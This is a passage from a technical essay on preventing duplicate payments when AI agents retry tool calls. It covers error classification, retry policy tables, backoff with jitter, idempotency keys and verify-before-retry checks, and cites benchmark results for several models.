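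A 503 needs the most care because the service may or may not have acted on the request. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its book on running large services, recommends that an overloaded server return 503 to new requests once too many are in flight. A server that follows this advice has done nothing with the rejected request, but a gateway may also return 503 after passing a request on. Unless the payment service's documentation rules this out, a 503 on a payment belongs in the ambiguous class.

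When a connection fails, the timing determines whether a payment may exist. If the client never found the server's address, it sent nothing and no payment can exist. If the connection broke after the client sent the request, the payment may have gone through. AWS's libraries put both cases in one category because they retry both. A wrapper for payments should separate them if the client library exposes the difference, and otherwise treat both as ambiguous.

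MCP can hide all this because its specification uses the same flag, `isError: true`, for API failures, invalid arguments and broken business rules. The status code may appear only in the message text, or not at all. The specification also recommends passing these errors to the model, which can then "self-correct and retry with adjusted parameters". That works for a misspelt date, but after a timeout the model could make a second payment with slightly different arguments. If the developer controls the MCP server, it is best to classify errors there, where the original status is still available. Trusted code should treat any error it can't classify as ambiguous.

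### When a retry is admissible

Liu and colleagues put the central decision into one rule in RetryBench:

AdmitRetry(*a*; *o*, *c*) = ProtectedReplay(*a*, *c*) ∨ ∀*w* ∈ W(*o*, *c*) [Terminal(*w*) ∧ EffectFree(*w*)]

Here *a* is the proposed retry, including any key, *o* is what the caller has observed, and *c* is what the service guarantees. W(*o*, *c*) is the set of states the world could be in, given *o* and *c*. The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ∀ means "for every".

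A retry is admissible in two situations. The first is when the service enforces a guarantee that repeating the operation with the same key will have no further effect. The guarantee has to cover the same arguments, and the key must still be within its scope and retention period. The retry must also reuse the key sent with the original call, because the service can't match a new key to that call.

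In the other case, the evidence shows that the original request has ended and had no effect. A payment that was sent without an idempotency key and timed out fails this test even if a lookup finds nothing, because the request may still be in flight. It would pass if the service reported that the request had ended in failure.

Under this rule, a team judges a decision by the evidence it had, whatever the result. Liu and colleagues replayed each decision in three states consistent with a timeout and an empty lookup: the request had failed, it was still running, or it had succeeded but the lookup was out of date. An unprotected retry works in the first state and creates a duplicate in the other two. A team that looks only at results could see the retry work and conclude that its policy was sound.

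If contradictory evidence leaves W empty, a literal implementation of the formula approves the retry, because a statement about every member of an empty set is true by default. This could happen if the payment service rejected the request with a 400 but its records showed the payment anyway. Liu and colleagues require W to contain at least one state, and treat an empty set as an inconsistency that the caller must reject. Trusted code should then stop and alert someone.

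All four tasks create something new, and the formula has no term for naturally idempotent tools. A policy can treat such a tool as protected by its own definition, as long as the retry uses the same arguments and the caveat about other people's changes doesn't apply.

The rule determines only whether a retry is allowed. If the payment request returns a 400, it has finished and had no effect, so the rule allows a retry, but the retry would fail in the same way.

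### The policy table

Combining the tool classes with the error classes gives the core of the policy.

| Tool class | Rejected (400, 401, 403) | Rate limit (429) | Temporary refusal (503) | Ambiguous (timeout, 500, dropped connection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Stop and report the cause | Wait, then resend | Wait, then resend | Wait, then resend |
| Naturally idempotent | Stop and report the cause | Wait, then resend | Wait, then resend | Wait, then resend the same arguments |
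| Accepts a key | Stop and report the cause | Wait, then resend with the same key | Wait, then resend with the same key | Wait, then resend with the same key |
| No key, but can be read back | Stop and report the cause | Wait, then resend | Wait, then resend if the documentation rules out an effect | Hold the request and start a read-back |
| No key and no read-back | Stop and report the cause | Wait, then resend | Wait, then resend if the documentation rules out an effect | Hold the request and ask a person |

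The tool class makes a real difference only in the last column of the table, so a reviewer should spend time there.

"Stop" ends the automatic retries. The model can still correct a rejected argument, and trusted code can renew an expired login and send the request again, since the service did nothing the first time.

The table applies to an operation's whole history, because the latest error alone can be misleading. Suppose the first attempt to pay invoice 1042 times out, and the second gets a 403 because the company's login has just expired. The 403 means the second attempt moved no money, but the first may have gone through. Code that checks only the last error would mark the payment as refused, and the model might then suggest a bank transfer. Once any attempt has been ambiguous, the operation should stay in the last column until that attempt's outcome is known.

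### What happens when code ignores the last column

Li tested two versions of retry code with no tool classes. The broad version was the silent client retry described earlier, which also covered rate limits. The narrow version resent calls only after a 429 or 503. The table gives exactly-once success over the faulted runs.

| Model | No retry code | Retries timeouts, server errors and 429 | Retries only 429 and 503 |
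|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 79% | 51% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 51% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 51% | 74% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 59% | 48% | 59% |

Across the four models, the broad version caused the drop from 72% to 50% mentioned earlier, because it turned every lost reply into a duplicate before the model could check. The models also performed almost equally well, so a company that paid for the strongest one would have lost most of the benefit. Even the weakest model on its own did better than code that retried blindly.

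A team that tracked only completion and cost would miss the damage and count the broad version as an improvement. With it, the agents still completed the task in every run. They made 6.6 tool calls per run, down from 8.7, used about 30% fewer tokens and finished in less than half the simulated time.

The narrow version did no such harm, but it helped little. Models rarely created duplicates after a clear refusal, so it had few to prevent, and it saved only a few tool calls. Blind retries would do less damage in a system where replies go missing less often than in LIMBO.

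### Setting the timing

The first timing to set for a payment call is its timeout. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and setting the timeout at the response time that only that share of requests exceeds, with an allowance for network delay when calls cross the internet. At 0.1%, ten of every 10,000 payments would time out even if nothing was wrong, and most of those would probably go through. If the tool doesn't support idempotency keys, someone has to check whether each of those payments went through, so a longer timeout is worth the extra wait.

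After a failure, trusted code should wait, and wait longer after each further failure. This is exponential backoff. If many clients fail at the same moment, equal waits would make them all return together, so the code also multiplies each wait by a random number, known as jitter. AWS's libraries use this formula:

delay = random(0, 1) × min(cap, base × 2ⁿ)

The number *n* is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second and so on. AWS's current rules, which users still have to switch on, set the base to 50 milliseconds for most temporary errors and one second for rate limits, and cap the wait at 20 seconds.

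A supplier payment can wait longer. The schedule below uses a base of 30 seconds, a cap of 120 seconds, a 30-second timeout and at most four attempts. These values are illustrative, and the random numbers are one possible draw.

| Attempt at invoice 1042 | Longest possible wait | Random number | Actual wait | Sent at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | None | 0 s | Timeout at 30 s |
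| 2 | 30 s | 0.67 | 20 s | 50 s | Timeout at 80 s |
| 3 | 60 s | 0.25 | 15 s | 95 s | Timeout at 125 s |
| 4 | 120 s | 0.80 | 96 s | 221 s | Payment number at 223 s |

The second wait was shorter than the first, which is normal with jitter. If all four attempts timed out and every wait between them were as long as possible, the sequence would take 330 seconds.

A service may also specify a wait, usually in a `Retry-After` header sent with a 429 or 503. AWS's libraries follow their own version of this header, but add at most five seconds to the wait they had already computed. A payment policy with only four attempts should require the full wait, because an early retry will probably waste one of them. If the requested wait runs past the deadline, trusted code should stop retrying.

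The deadline is the latest time at which trusted code may still be working on the payment, perhaps ten minutes after the first attempt. It has to fall well within the key's retention period. Google recommends passing a deadline down through every service involved. If the first service has 30 seconds and uses seven, it gives the next one 23. Google's aim is to save work, since a server can drop a request whose caller has gone. For payments, passing the deadline down also helps prevent late commits. In Google's example, a request with a ten-second deadline spends 11 seconds in a queue. If that request were a payment, a server that ignored the deadline would commit it late.

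A retry budget protects the service by limiting a client's total retries across all operations, in addition to the attempt limit on each one. Amazon's article calls retries "selfish" because each uses more of the server's time to improve one caller's chances, and during an overload they can prolong the failure. Google suggests a budget for each process, such as 60 retries a minute. AWS's libraries start with 500 tokens and deduct 14 for each retry after a temporary error, or five after a rate-limit error. A request that succeeds the first time adds back one token. In a complete outage, the client could make 35 retries before exhausting the budget, then would return errors immediately.

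Reaching any of these limits leaves the payment's outcome unknown. After four timeouts, or when the budget blocks the next attempt, trusted code should keep invoice 1042 marked as unconfirmed and pass it to a read-back or a person.

### Giving one layer the job

All these limits assume that only one piece of software is retrying. In the example in Google's chapter, three layers of a website each make up to four attempts, so a single click can send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the database. The Amazon article's example has five layers with three tries each, which can produce up to 243 requests.

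If an agent's workflow engine, harness and client library each make four attempts, the payment service receives 64 requests for invoice 1042. Without idempotency keys, it could pay the $500 invoice 64 times, for a total of $32,000. If the client library creates a new key every time the harness calls it, the service can merge only the four requests within each call, so it could still make up to 16 payments, or $8,000.

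Retries at different layers can also overlap. A harness might time out a tool call after 60 seconds while the client underneath is still working through its 330-second retry schedule. If the harness then runs the tool again, two sets of retries run at once, and neither has a correct count of attempts.

For operations that use few resources, Amazon usually retries at a single point in the stack. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) recommends limiting lower layers to zero or one retry, so that higher layers handle retries. In an agent, the top layer is a poor choice because it is either the model or an engine that may run the model again. The client at the bottom has no operation record. The tool wrapper between them has the tool's class, the idempotency key, the deadline and the attempts so far, so it should handle the retries. For anything that moves money, no other layer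 should retry.

The value that turns off a library's retries depends on whether the setting counts attempts or retries. In AWS's libraries, a maximum of 3 means one request and two retries, so a value of 1 turns retries off. In a library that counts retries, a value of 1 would still allow one silent retry.

The policy entry for the payment tool might then look like this:

```yaml
create_payment:
  class: accepts_key
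  class_confirmed_by: payments_team
  key_retention_hours: 24
  request_timeout_seconds: 30
  max_attempts: 4            # includes the first request
  backoff:
    base_seconds: 30
    cap_seconds: 120
    jitter: full
  deadline_seconds: 600
  honour_retry_after: true
  treat_503_as: ambiguous    # until the documentation rules out an effect
  treat_unknown_errors_as: ambiguous
  when_limits_reached: keep_unconfirmed_and_escalate
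  other_layers:
    client_max_attempts: 1
    harness_tool_retries: 0
    workflow_step_retries: 0
```

The code that creates the client should also set its retry limit. In AWS's libraries, a value set in code overrides environment variables and shared configuration files, so a colleague who raises the limit for another program on the same machine won't turn silent payment retries back on.

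## Creating an idempotency key for the original intent

The retry policy lets trusted code resend the payment for invoice 1042 after a timeout, as long as every attempt uses the same idempotency key. The service doesn't interpret this string and only compares it with the keys it has stored. If the caller sends the same payment under two keys, the supplier may be paid twice, for a total of $1,000. The service also won't make a separate payment that reuses an earlier payment's key. The caller therefore has to create one key for each intended payment and keep it for every attempt, whatever the model or the client library does afterwards.

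### What the service does with a key

Payment companies introduced idempotency keys without a common standard, and there still isn't a finished one. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes a standard header in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. The version of 22 October 2026 is still a working-group draft, and the previous one (Jena and Dalal, 2025) expired in April. The 2026 draft lists Stripe and Adyen among the companies that already use an `Idempotency-Key` header. PayPal calls its header `PayPal-Request-Id`, and Square puts the key in the request body, so the wrapper has to put the key where each service expects it.

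The table compares the draft with version 1 of Stripe's API, as Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes it.

| Request that arrives | IETF draft | Stripe API v1 |
|---|---|---|
| First request with this key | Process it normally | Executes it and saves the response |
| Same key and arguments, first request finished | Respond as for a completed request | Returns the saved response, even if it was an error |
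| Same key, different arguments | Return a 422 error | Returns an error |
| Same key, first request still running | Return a 409 error | Returns a 409 error |
| Same key, after the service has deleted it | Depends on the service's published expiry policy | Executes it as a new request |

When a key arrives for the first time, the service must store it and carry out the operation in a single all-or-nothing step, as Amazon engineer Malcolm Featonby explains in *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs* (copied at length by a reader to the annotation site Hypothesis, 2021). If the service stored the key and crashed before paying, every retry would look like a repeat of a payment that never happened. If it paid and crashed before storing the key, the next retry would pay again.

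Stripe saves a result only after the operation has begun to execute. A request that fails validation or hits a rate limit leaves no saved result, so the client can reuse the key.

When the same key arrives again with the same arguments, the service has to respond without paying again. Version 1 of Stripe's API returns the original status code and body, with the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true`. Amazon's EC2, which rents out virtual machines, returns the machine's current state instead, without starting a second machine. In Featonby's example, the first response describes a new machine as pending, and the response to a repeat a few minutes later describes it as running. After someone shuts the machine down, a third request with the same key gets a response describing it as terminated. Featonby prefers this to an error such as `ResourceAlreadyExists`, which would leave the caller unsure whether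 its own request had created the machine.

Other Amazon guidance, AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, describes behaviour closer to Stripe's. A repeated request gets an identical response even if the system's state has since changed. If the supplier returned the $500 and a delayed retry then arrived, such a service would replay the original success response. That response is evidence that the payment happened, but the supplier may no longer have the money.

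Version 1 of Stripe's API also saves 500 errors. Suppose the first attempt to pay invoice 1042 begins to execute and ends in a 500 error. The $500 may have moved, but every retry with the same key will return the same error for as long as Stripe keeps the key. Trusted code should stop resending when it receives a 500 error with `Idempotent-Replayed: true`, leave the payment marked as unconfirmed and start a read-back. A new key would get a new response but might also cause a second payment, so Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers not to use one until they have resolved the original outcome. Version 2 of the API handles this better, because a retry makes Stripe try to finish failed or partly failed work and return an updated response.

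To detect changed arguments, a service has to store the original ones or a fingerprint of them. Jena and colleagues allow the fingerprint to cover the whole request or only selected fields, so a reworded memo may cause an error at one service and go undetected at another. Featonby explains that Amazon returns an error because it is safest to assume that a caller who changed the arguments wanted a different outcome.

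A 409 shows that a request with this key is still running, so trusted code should wait and resend with the same key. The retry policy needs a separate entry for 409s, because most other 4xx errors mean that the service rejected the request. The wrapper should also check the error code, since Stripe uses 409 for other conflicts.

The key still prevents a second payment if the attempts arrive out of order. If the first attempt is waiting in a queue when the retry reaches the service, the service processes the retry, pays the $500 and stores the key. When the first attempt arrives, the service finds the same key and pays nothing more.

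### Why ordinary keys don't fit agents

In ordinary software, the code that catches a timeout also sends the retry, and it still has the idempotency key in memory. tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026) points out that the usual design assumes the caller repeats its request byte for byte. Another tianpan.co post adds the assumption that the client knows it is retrying. An agent can break both assumptions because the model's retry arrives as a new tool call, perhaps with different wording.

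Stripe's client libraries and Amazon's command-line tool can create keys automatically, but each key covers only the retries within one call to the library or tool. Stripe tells developers whose software retries across separate calls to generate and store their own key.

There are five common ways to make that key. Three tests, all based on the $500 payment, show where they differ:

- **Reworded memo.** The first attempt times out, and the model calls the tool again with the memo "Payment for invoice 1042" instead of "Invoice 1042". Both calls should have the same key.
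- **Bucket boundary.** The first attempt goes out at 11:59:40, and the model calls the tool again at 12:00:30. Both calls should have the same key.
- **Two genuine payments.** The company also owes the supplier $500 on invoice 1043, and pays both invoices on the same day. The two payments should have different keys.

| Source of the key | Reworded memo | Bucket boundary | Two genuine payments |
|---|---|---|---|
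| Written by the model | Key may change | Key may change | Usually two keys, but nothing guarantees it |
| Hash of the request body | Key changes | Same key | One key if the bodies are identical |
| Hash with a time bucket | Key changes | Key changes | One key if the bodies and the bucket are identical |
| Random value stored with the operation | Same key | Same key | Two keys |
| Run and step identifiers | Same key if the call belongs to the same step | Same key if the call belongs to the same step | Two keys if the payments are separate steps |

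Using the same key for two intended payments can cause the service to skip the second, which may be harder to notice than the duplicate payment that can result from changing the key on a retry. If two $500 payments for separate invoices have the same key and identical bodies, the service responds to the second request with the first payment's number. The agent then reports that it has paid both invoices, but the supplier has received only $500.

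### Keys written by the model

Models often write sensible keys. In one LIMBO run, Claude Opus 5.5 used `lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon`, which combines the product, version, action and platform. A model that builds a key this way can rebuild it later, even if the first call is no longer in its conversation. But it might not choose the same words again. Adding "-retry1", as in the earlier example, is a natural way to label a second attempt, but it makes the key useless for detecting a duplicate.

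Descriptive keys can collide. A model might choose `supplier-payment-500` for two separate invoices. If the request bodies differ, the service will probably report a mismatch, but if they are identical, it will drop the second payment.

### Hashes of the request

A hash function turns the request into a short digest, so identical requests produce identical keys. Trusted code can compute the key without storing anything, and the model can't choose it. But the request includes text the model wrote, so a different memo produces a different key. Even a harmless formatting difference, such as "500" versus "500.00", changes the hash unless the wrapper normalises the values first.

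Leaving the memo out of the hash keeps the key the same when the call is reworded, but it may also give two separate payments the same key. Some payment interfaces have no field for an invoice number, so "1042" and "1043" might appear only in the memo. The payee, amount and currency are the same for both payments.

A hash of the arguments can't show how many times the caller wants something done. Stitch Fix's *Patterns of Service-oriented Architecture* (2017) gives the example of two purchases for the same amount. Featonby reports that Amazon considered treating identical requests as duplicates but found that this doesn't always work. Two identical requests to create a database table within a short time are probably duplicates, but a customer may well want two identical virtual machines. Amazon prefers an identifier supplied by the caller, who knows the intention.

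AWS's more recent guidance for agents, *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, recommends deterministic keys generated from the operation's inputs, so that every retry has the same key. This is safe only if the inputs identify one intended effect. The supplier and amount aren't enough to identify a payment, but adding the invoice number might be. Stripe also allows a key derived from an object such as a shopping cart, which protects against a customer submitting the same cart twice.

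An invoice number is a much better key than a hash of the model's wording, but it is not perfect. If a company pays an invoice in two instalments, both payments would have the same key. The service may also save a refusal under the key `invoice-1042`, for example because the company's account was short of money. A retry with that key would then return the old refusal even after the company had added money.

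### Hashes with a time bucket

A time bucket is a way to let identical payments through on different occasions. The code rounds the current time down to, say, the hour, and includes the result in the hash. Mansoor and colleagues use this formula for the wrapper they tested:

*k* = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

The payload is the content of the request, so rewording the memo changes this key too. The key also changes when a retry falls in a different time bucket. With one-hour buckets, the first attempt at 11:59:40 belongs to the 11:00 bucket and the call at 12:00:30 to the 12:00 bucket, so they get different keys even if every argument is the same.

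If payments start at random times, a repeated call made *d* seconds after the first crosses a bucket boundary with probability *d*/*B*, where *B* is the bucket length in seconds and *d* is smaller than *B*. With a one-hour bucket, the probability is about 1.4% after 50 seconds and 6.1% after 221 seconds. A 24-hour bucket reduces the 221-second figure to about 0.3%, but identical payments made on the same day then share a key. Shorter buckets give different keys to more genuinely separate payments, but also to more retries, so no bucket length solves both problems.

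Mansoor and colleagues' algorithm receives the key as an input and reuses it on every attempt, so it avoids the boundary problem within a single tool call. The problem returns if the model writes a new call and the wrapper computes the key again. The formula also includes the agent's identifier, so a second agent that took over the unpaid invoice would produce a new key.

### Run and step identifiers

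Software that runs a job as a series of steps can make a key from the run and step identifiers. tianpan.co's *The Idempotency Problem in Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) recommends that the agent's runtime, rather than the model, generate and maintain keys for each workflow step. Such a key works well if a developer has defined a step called "pay invoice 1042", because rewording the memo or waiting an hour doesn't change the step's identifier.

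A key built from run and step identifiers works less well when the model chooses the steps. If the first payment call is step 6 and the model reads the timeout and calls the tool again, the second call may be step 7 and get a new key. Restarting the job can also create a new run identifier. A single step that pays two invoices would give both payments the same key. Step identifiers are therefore suitable only if each one corresponds to one intended effect and stays the same when the model retries.

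AWS documentation on workflow steps recommends generating a key once inside a step and passing it to every attempt of the step that has the side effect. It warns that a key generated outside a step changes when the workflow replays. The software needs to save the key, because running the code again may generate a different one.

### A random key stored with the operation

A random value passes all three tests because it doesn't depend on the request, the time or the step. Trusted code generates the key once, when creating the operation record for invoice 1042, and reads it from that record for every later attempt. Invoice 1043 has its own record and key.

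Stripe and the IETF draft both recommend a UUID, a standard 36-character identifier that can be generated at random, or a similar random string. Stripe also advises against keys containing email addresses or other personal identifiers. Jena and colleagues recommend randomness for security, because an attacker who can guess a key may be able to retrieve another client's saved responses. They also recommend that services combine the key with something specific to the client, but a caller can't be sure that every service does so.

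Even with a random key, trusted code has to work out which record a second call from the model belongs to. If it creates a new record for every call, each call gets a new key and the supplier may be paid twice. The record needs an identifier for the intent, which trusted code uses to find the stored key. For a supplier payment, the invoice number in the company's accounts is a good choice.

Some tasks have no such number. For example, a user might ask an agent to send two identical $20 gift cards to the same person. Trusted code can create two operation records before the agent starts, and the model can refer to them by their identifiers but cannot create more. Mixing up the identifiers does little harm. If the request for the first card times out and the model retries with the second card's identifier, trusted code sends the second card and then settles the first under its own key, so the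 recipient still gets two cards.

### The recommended procedure

For invoice 1042, trusted code should do the following when the model calls `create_payment`:

1. Check the arguments and put them in a fixed format, taking the supplier's account number from the company's records. Discard any idempotency key the model supplied.
2. Look for an existing operation record for invoice 1042. If there is one, use it and don't create another.
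3. If there is none, create a record containing the complete request and a random key, and save it before sending anything.
4. Send the stored request with the stored key. For every retry that the policy allows, send the same request and key again.
5. Save the payment number when it arrives, and return the state of the operation to the model.

In Python-like code, it might look like this:

```python
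def create_payment(call):
    # Check and normalise the arguments; discard any key the model wrote.
    request = build_request(call.arguments)

    # The database allows one record per invoice, except for records
    # whose request definitely failed.
    operation, created = operations.get_or_create(
        intent=("pay_invoice", request.invoice_number),
        request=request,
        idempotency_key=str(uuid4()),
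    )

    if created:
        # Every attempt uses the stored request and the stored key.
        return send_under_retry_policy(operation)

    if same_payment(operation.request, request):
        return report_state(operation)

    return report_conflict(operation)   # Send nothing.
```

`get_or_create` saves the new request and key only if no suitable record exists. The database itself has to enforce this, because a model can write two calls for the same invoice in one turn, and the harness may run them at the same time. If looking for a record and creating one were separate commands, both calls could find nothing and each create a record.

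The function `same_payment` compares the payee, amount and currency but ignores the memo. If the model only rewords the memo, trusted code keeps the original wording and returns the existing operation's state. If it sent the new memo with the old key, the service would either ignore the change or return a mismatch error.

The tool's input format should also omit the key, so that the model never has to supply one. If the tool comes from an MCP server that exposes the key as an argument, the harness can hide that argument from the model and add the stored value before sending the call. Li similarly recommends that the harness fix one key for each intent and replace any other key the model supplies on a retry.

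### When an argument has to change

Sometimes the stored request is no longer what the company wants. Suppose the $500 payment times out, and a clerk then finds a credit note that reduces invoice 1042 to $450. A payment of $450 is a different effect, so it needs a new operation with a new key. So does a change of payee or currency. Jena and colleagues forbid reusing a key with a different payload.

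The new key prevents the $450 payment from being repeated, but it doesn't affect the $500 payment, which may have already gone through or still be in progress. If trusted code sent the new request immediately, the supplier could receive $950. Stripe therefore requires the caller to establish that the original operation didn't succeed and isn't still running before sending changed parameters.

If the old operation definitely failed, trusted code marks it as failed and creates the $450 operation. If it succeeded, the company has overpaid the supplier by $50 and needs a refund or a credit rather than another payment. If the outcome is still unknown, trusted code should hold the new payment and block other ways of paying the invoice.

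If trusted code resends the old request to find out whether the first attempt ran, and it never did, the resend will cause the $500 payment. The original key only prevents a second one. That was fine while the company wanted to pay $500, but once the amount has changed, trusted code should stop retrying the old request and use a read-back, or cancel the payment if the service offers a cancellation that it can confirm.

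The same rule covers a payment that the service definitely refused. If the company's account was short of money, the service may have saved the refusal under the old key. After someone adds money, trusted code can close the old record and create another with a new key, even though the arguments haven't changed. This is safe only if every earlier attempt definitely failed.

Most format corrections happen before a key exists. If the model writes "500 dollars", the wrapper can reject or correct the call before creating one. If the service finds an error that the wrapper missed, trusted code should close the rejected record and create a new one, with a new key, for the corrected request. Version 1 of Stripe's API saves no result for a request that fails validation, so the old key could be reused there, but a new key avoids depending on that detail.

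### Why one key is enough

Li states the guarantee formally as Proposition 2. It assumes that a service executes the request for each key at most once and returns the original outcome for repeats, and that a batch interrupted under a key resumes where it stopped. Under these assumptions, a caller that resends the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement gets exactly one effect in all five states described earlier, from never executed to executed twice.

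The proof that the request takes effect exactly once has two parts. Every copy of the request has the same key, including a copy still in flight and one that the network delivered twice, so at most one can have an effect. The caller keeps sending until it receives an acknowledgement, so at least one does.

The caller can retry the payment for invoice 1042 without knowing what happened to the first attempt. If the first attempt was lost, the retry makes the payment. If only the reply was lost, the retry returns the original payment number. If the first attempt is still in flight, whichever copy reaches the service first makes the payment. Redelivery is also harmless if the first attempt already has the key, so trusted code has to create the key before it sends anything.

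The proposition requires the caller to keep retrying until it receives an acknowledgement, but a real policy stops after a few attempts or at a deadline. The payment may then not have happened, though the key still prevents a duplicate. A saved 500 has a similar effect, because the caller can resend forever without receiving an acknowledgement. The proposition also requires the service to keep the key until the last copy of the request has arrived. A service that saves a half-finished batch as an error doesn't meet the condition about resuming, so its caller needs another way to finish the remaining payments.

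### What happens when every write accepts a key

In LIMBO's standard setting, few kinds of write accept an idempotency key. Li therefore created a second version in which every non-idempotent write accepts one, with rules modelled on Stripe's. The only other change was that each tool's documentation described the new argument. Four models ran the tasks in both versions: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

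The agents attached a key in 98% of faulted runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The table gives the duplicate rate for each fault. The wrapper is the same one used in the earlier experiment. It checks before repeating a request and attaches keys where the service accepts them.

| Fault | Standard services | Standard services with wrapper | Keys on every write | Keys on every write with wrapper |
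|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply lost after a timeout | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Server error after the effect | 21% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 68% | 9% | 7% |
| Partly finished batch | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

With the standard services, the wrapper eliminated duplicates from the three faults that a read-back can resolve, but it couldn't help with late commits or redelivery. Idempotency keys greatly reduced duplicates from both. With the wrapper and keys on every write, exactly-once success reached 99%.

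Keys also worked when late requests took from 40 seconds to two hours. In runs without the wrapper, keys raised exactly-once success for these faults from 34% to 92%. Average run time also fell from 2.8 simulated minutes to 0.9, perhaps because agents with a key had less reason to wait or investigate.

Li examined cases in which agents repeated a request that was still in flight. In 432 cases, the agent reused the original key, and none produced a duplicate. In another 56, the first attempt had no key, and 68% produced a duplicate. Adding a key to the retry couldn't help, because the service had no original key to match it against. In the remaining two cases, the agent changed the key for the retry, and both produced a duplicate.

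These figures support using keys and show why the model shouldn't manage them. The agents did the right thing in 432 of 490 cases (88%), but the other 58 produced about 40 duplicates. Trusted code that attaches a key to every first attempt and never changes it would remove both causes. Li expects that fixing one key for each intent would eliminate the changed keys, but doesn't report testing this. The wrapper in the experiment did less, and late commits still caused duplicates in 7% of its runs.

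The result doesn't seem to depend on the harness. Li ran GPT-5.6 Sol in the simple loop and in the three production harnesses. With the standard services, its duplicate rate was between 35% and 37%. With keys on every write, it was 0% in all four, even without the wrapper.

Li added these experiments after registering the main hypotheses, so they are exploratory, but the difference is large and the proposition explains it. A bigger limitation is that the simulated services applied the key rules perfectly, and the longest delay was two hours, far shorter than most retention periods. The results show how well agents do when services behave as documented, which real services may not always do.

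### Where the protection stops

A key protects invoice 1042 only while the service stores the key, and retention periods vary widely. Lead Bank, a US bank with a payments interface, documents a 48-hour period, after which the caller can reuse the key for another request. According to *ECS Idempotency*, a key for starting a task on AWS's container service lasts for 24 hours or the task's lifetime plus one hour, whichever is shorter.

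| Service | How long a key protects the operation |
|---|---|
| Stripe API v1 | At least 24 hours |
| Stripe API v2 | 30 days |
| Lead Bank | 48 hours |
| AWS container tasks | Up to 24 hours, but only one hour after the task stops |

A container task that runs for five minutes therefore has a key that lasts 65 minutes. A developer who assumed the key lasted 24 hours could start the task twice. For Stripe's version 1, "at least" means a key may still work after 24 hours, but the caller can't rely on it.

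If the outcome of the $500 payment is still unknown 24 hours after the first attempt, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one. The caller should look for the payment, inspect the original request in Stripe's dashboard and check Stripe's notifications about completed events. If the outcome is still unclear, the caller should contact Stripe support before paying again.

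Some services ignore keys without returning an error. Jena and colleagues warn that a client can't rely on the header unless the server is already known to support it. Three of the four platforms behind LIMBO's `publish` tool ignore the key. An MCP server can cause the same problem if it accepts a key from the agent but doesn't pass it on to the payment service. The test described earlier, sending the same request twice in a test account, should therefore follow the whole path of a real payment. Two requests with the same key should return the same payment number and leave only one payment in the account.

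The service's idempotency guarantee may also cover only its own records. For example, the payment service might store one payment for invoice 1042 and then ask a bank to transfer the money. If that request times out and the service retries it without sending the bank an idempotency key, the bank may transfer $500 twice, while the service's records still show a single payment. A database transaction can't include a transfer at another company, so each call from one system to the next needs its own protection against duplicates.

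The payment's idempotency key doesn't cover separate writes that follow the payment, such as a confirmation email or an entry in the accounts. Each of these needs its own operation record, and its own key if the service accepts one. Otherwise the agent's company could pay the supplier once but record the payment twice.

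## Recovering when the service accepts no key

Many services accept no idempotency key. Even at a service that does, the first attempt may have gone out without one, or the key may have expired before anyone learned what happened to the payment. Suppose that the service paying invoice 1042 accepts no key and the $500 request has timed out. Trusted code has five options, which it should try in this order:

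1. Read back, by asking the service whether the payment exists.
2. Wait and read back again, because the payment may still be in flight or not yet visible.
3. Ask a person, who may be able to learn more from the payment company than a read-back shows.
4. Report the payment as unresolved and keep blocking new payments of the invoice.
5. Compensate, by recovering the extra $500 if a second payment turns up.

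Resending is safe only after one of the first three options shows that the original request had no effect and can't take effect later, so resending isn't on the list.

### Checking before a retry

Mansoor and colleagues built their wrapper around a method they call verify-before-retry. For each tool, a developer writes a verifier, a read-only function that checks whether the service is in the state the call should have produced. The verifier returns true, false or unknown.

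The wrapper sends the request and looks at the reply. It passes a success or a definite failure straight back. If the reply is ambiguous, it waits for a backoff period, runs the verifier and acts on the answer:

| Verifier's answer | Meaning for invoice 1042 | What the wrapper does |
|---|---|---|
| True | The $500 payment exists | Returns success and sends nothing |
| False | The payment does not exist | Sends the request again, with the original key if there is one |
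| Unknown | The evidence is inconclusive, for example because the query failed | Sends nothing, waits again and repeats the check |

After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm returns "failure". This is wrong for a payment whose verifier kept returning "unknown", because a model told that the payment failed may suggest a bank transfer instead. Trusted code should return `outcome_unknown` in this case. The published pseudocode also stops after its last resend without reading the reply, so it would report a failure even if that attempt succeeded. A developer who copies the algorithm should correct both errors.

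### Why finding a record is not enough

A verifier that only looks for a record will mistake a half-finished write for a finished one. In one of Mansoor and colleagues' tasks, an agent records an invoice, and a fault can leave a row with fields missing. Their success condition for the state S′ after a call *a* therefore has three parts:

C(S′) = [row exists] ∧ [row.invoice_id = *a*.invoice_id] ∧ [row.amount = *a*.amount]

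To confirm a payment, the verifier should compare the payee, amount, currency, invoice number and status. If it looks for any $500 payment to the supplier, and the supplier received $500 for invoice 1043 this morning, it will report invoice 1042 as paid even if it wasn't. If the service has a free-text reference field, trusted code can put the operation's identifier there so that the read-back finds only this payment. The service won't use that reference to block a duplicate.

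A verifier can also be too strict. If the service lists the payment as "processing" and the verifier accepts only "completed", the verifier may return false, and the wrapper then pays again. The same thing can happen if the service shortens the memo and the verifier compares the full text. The verifier should therefore treat a partial match as unknown.

Nobody can derive these conditions from the tool's interface alone, so a person who knows the task has to do some work for each tool. Mansoor and colleagues suggest that a language model could interpret unstructured state, but for payments this would give the retry decision back to a model.

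### What checking achieved

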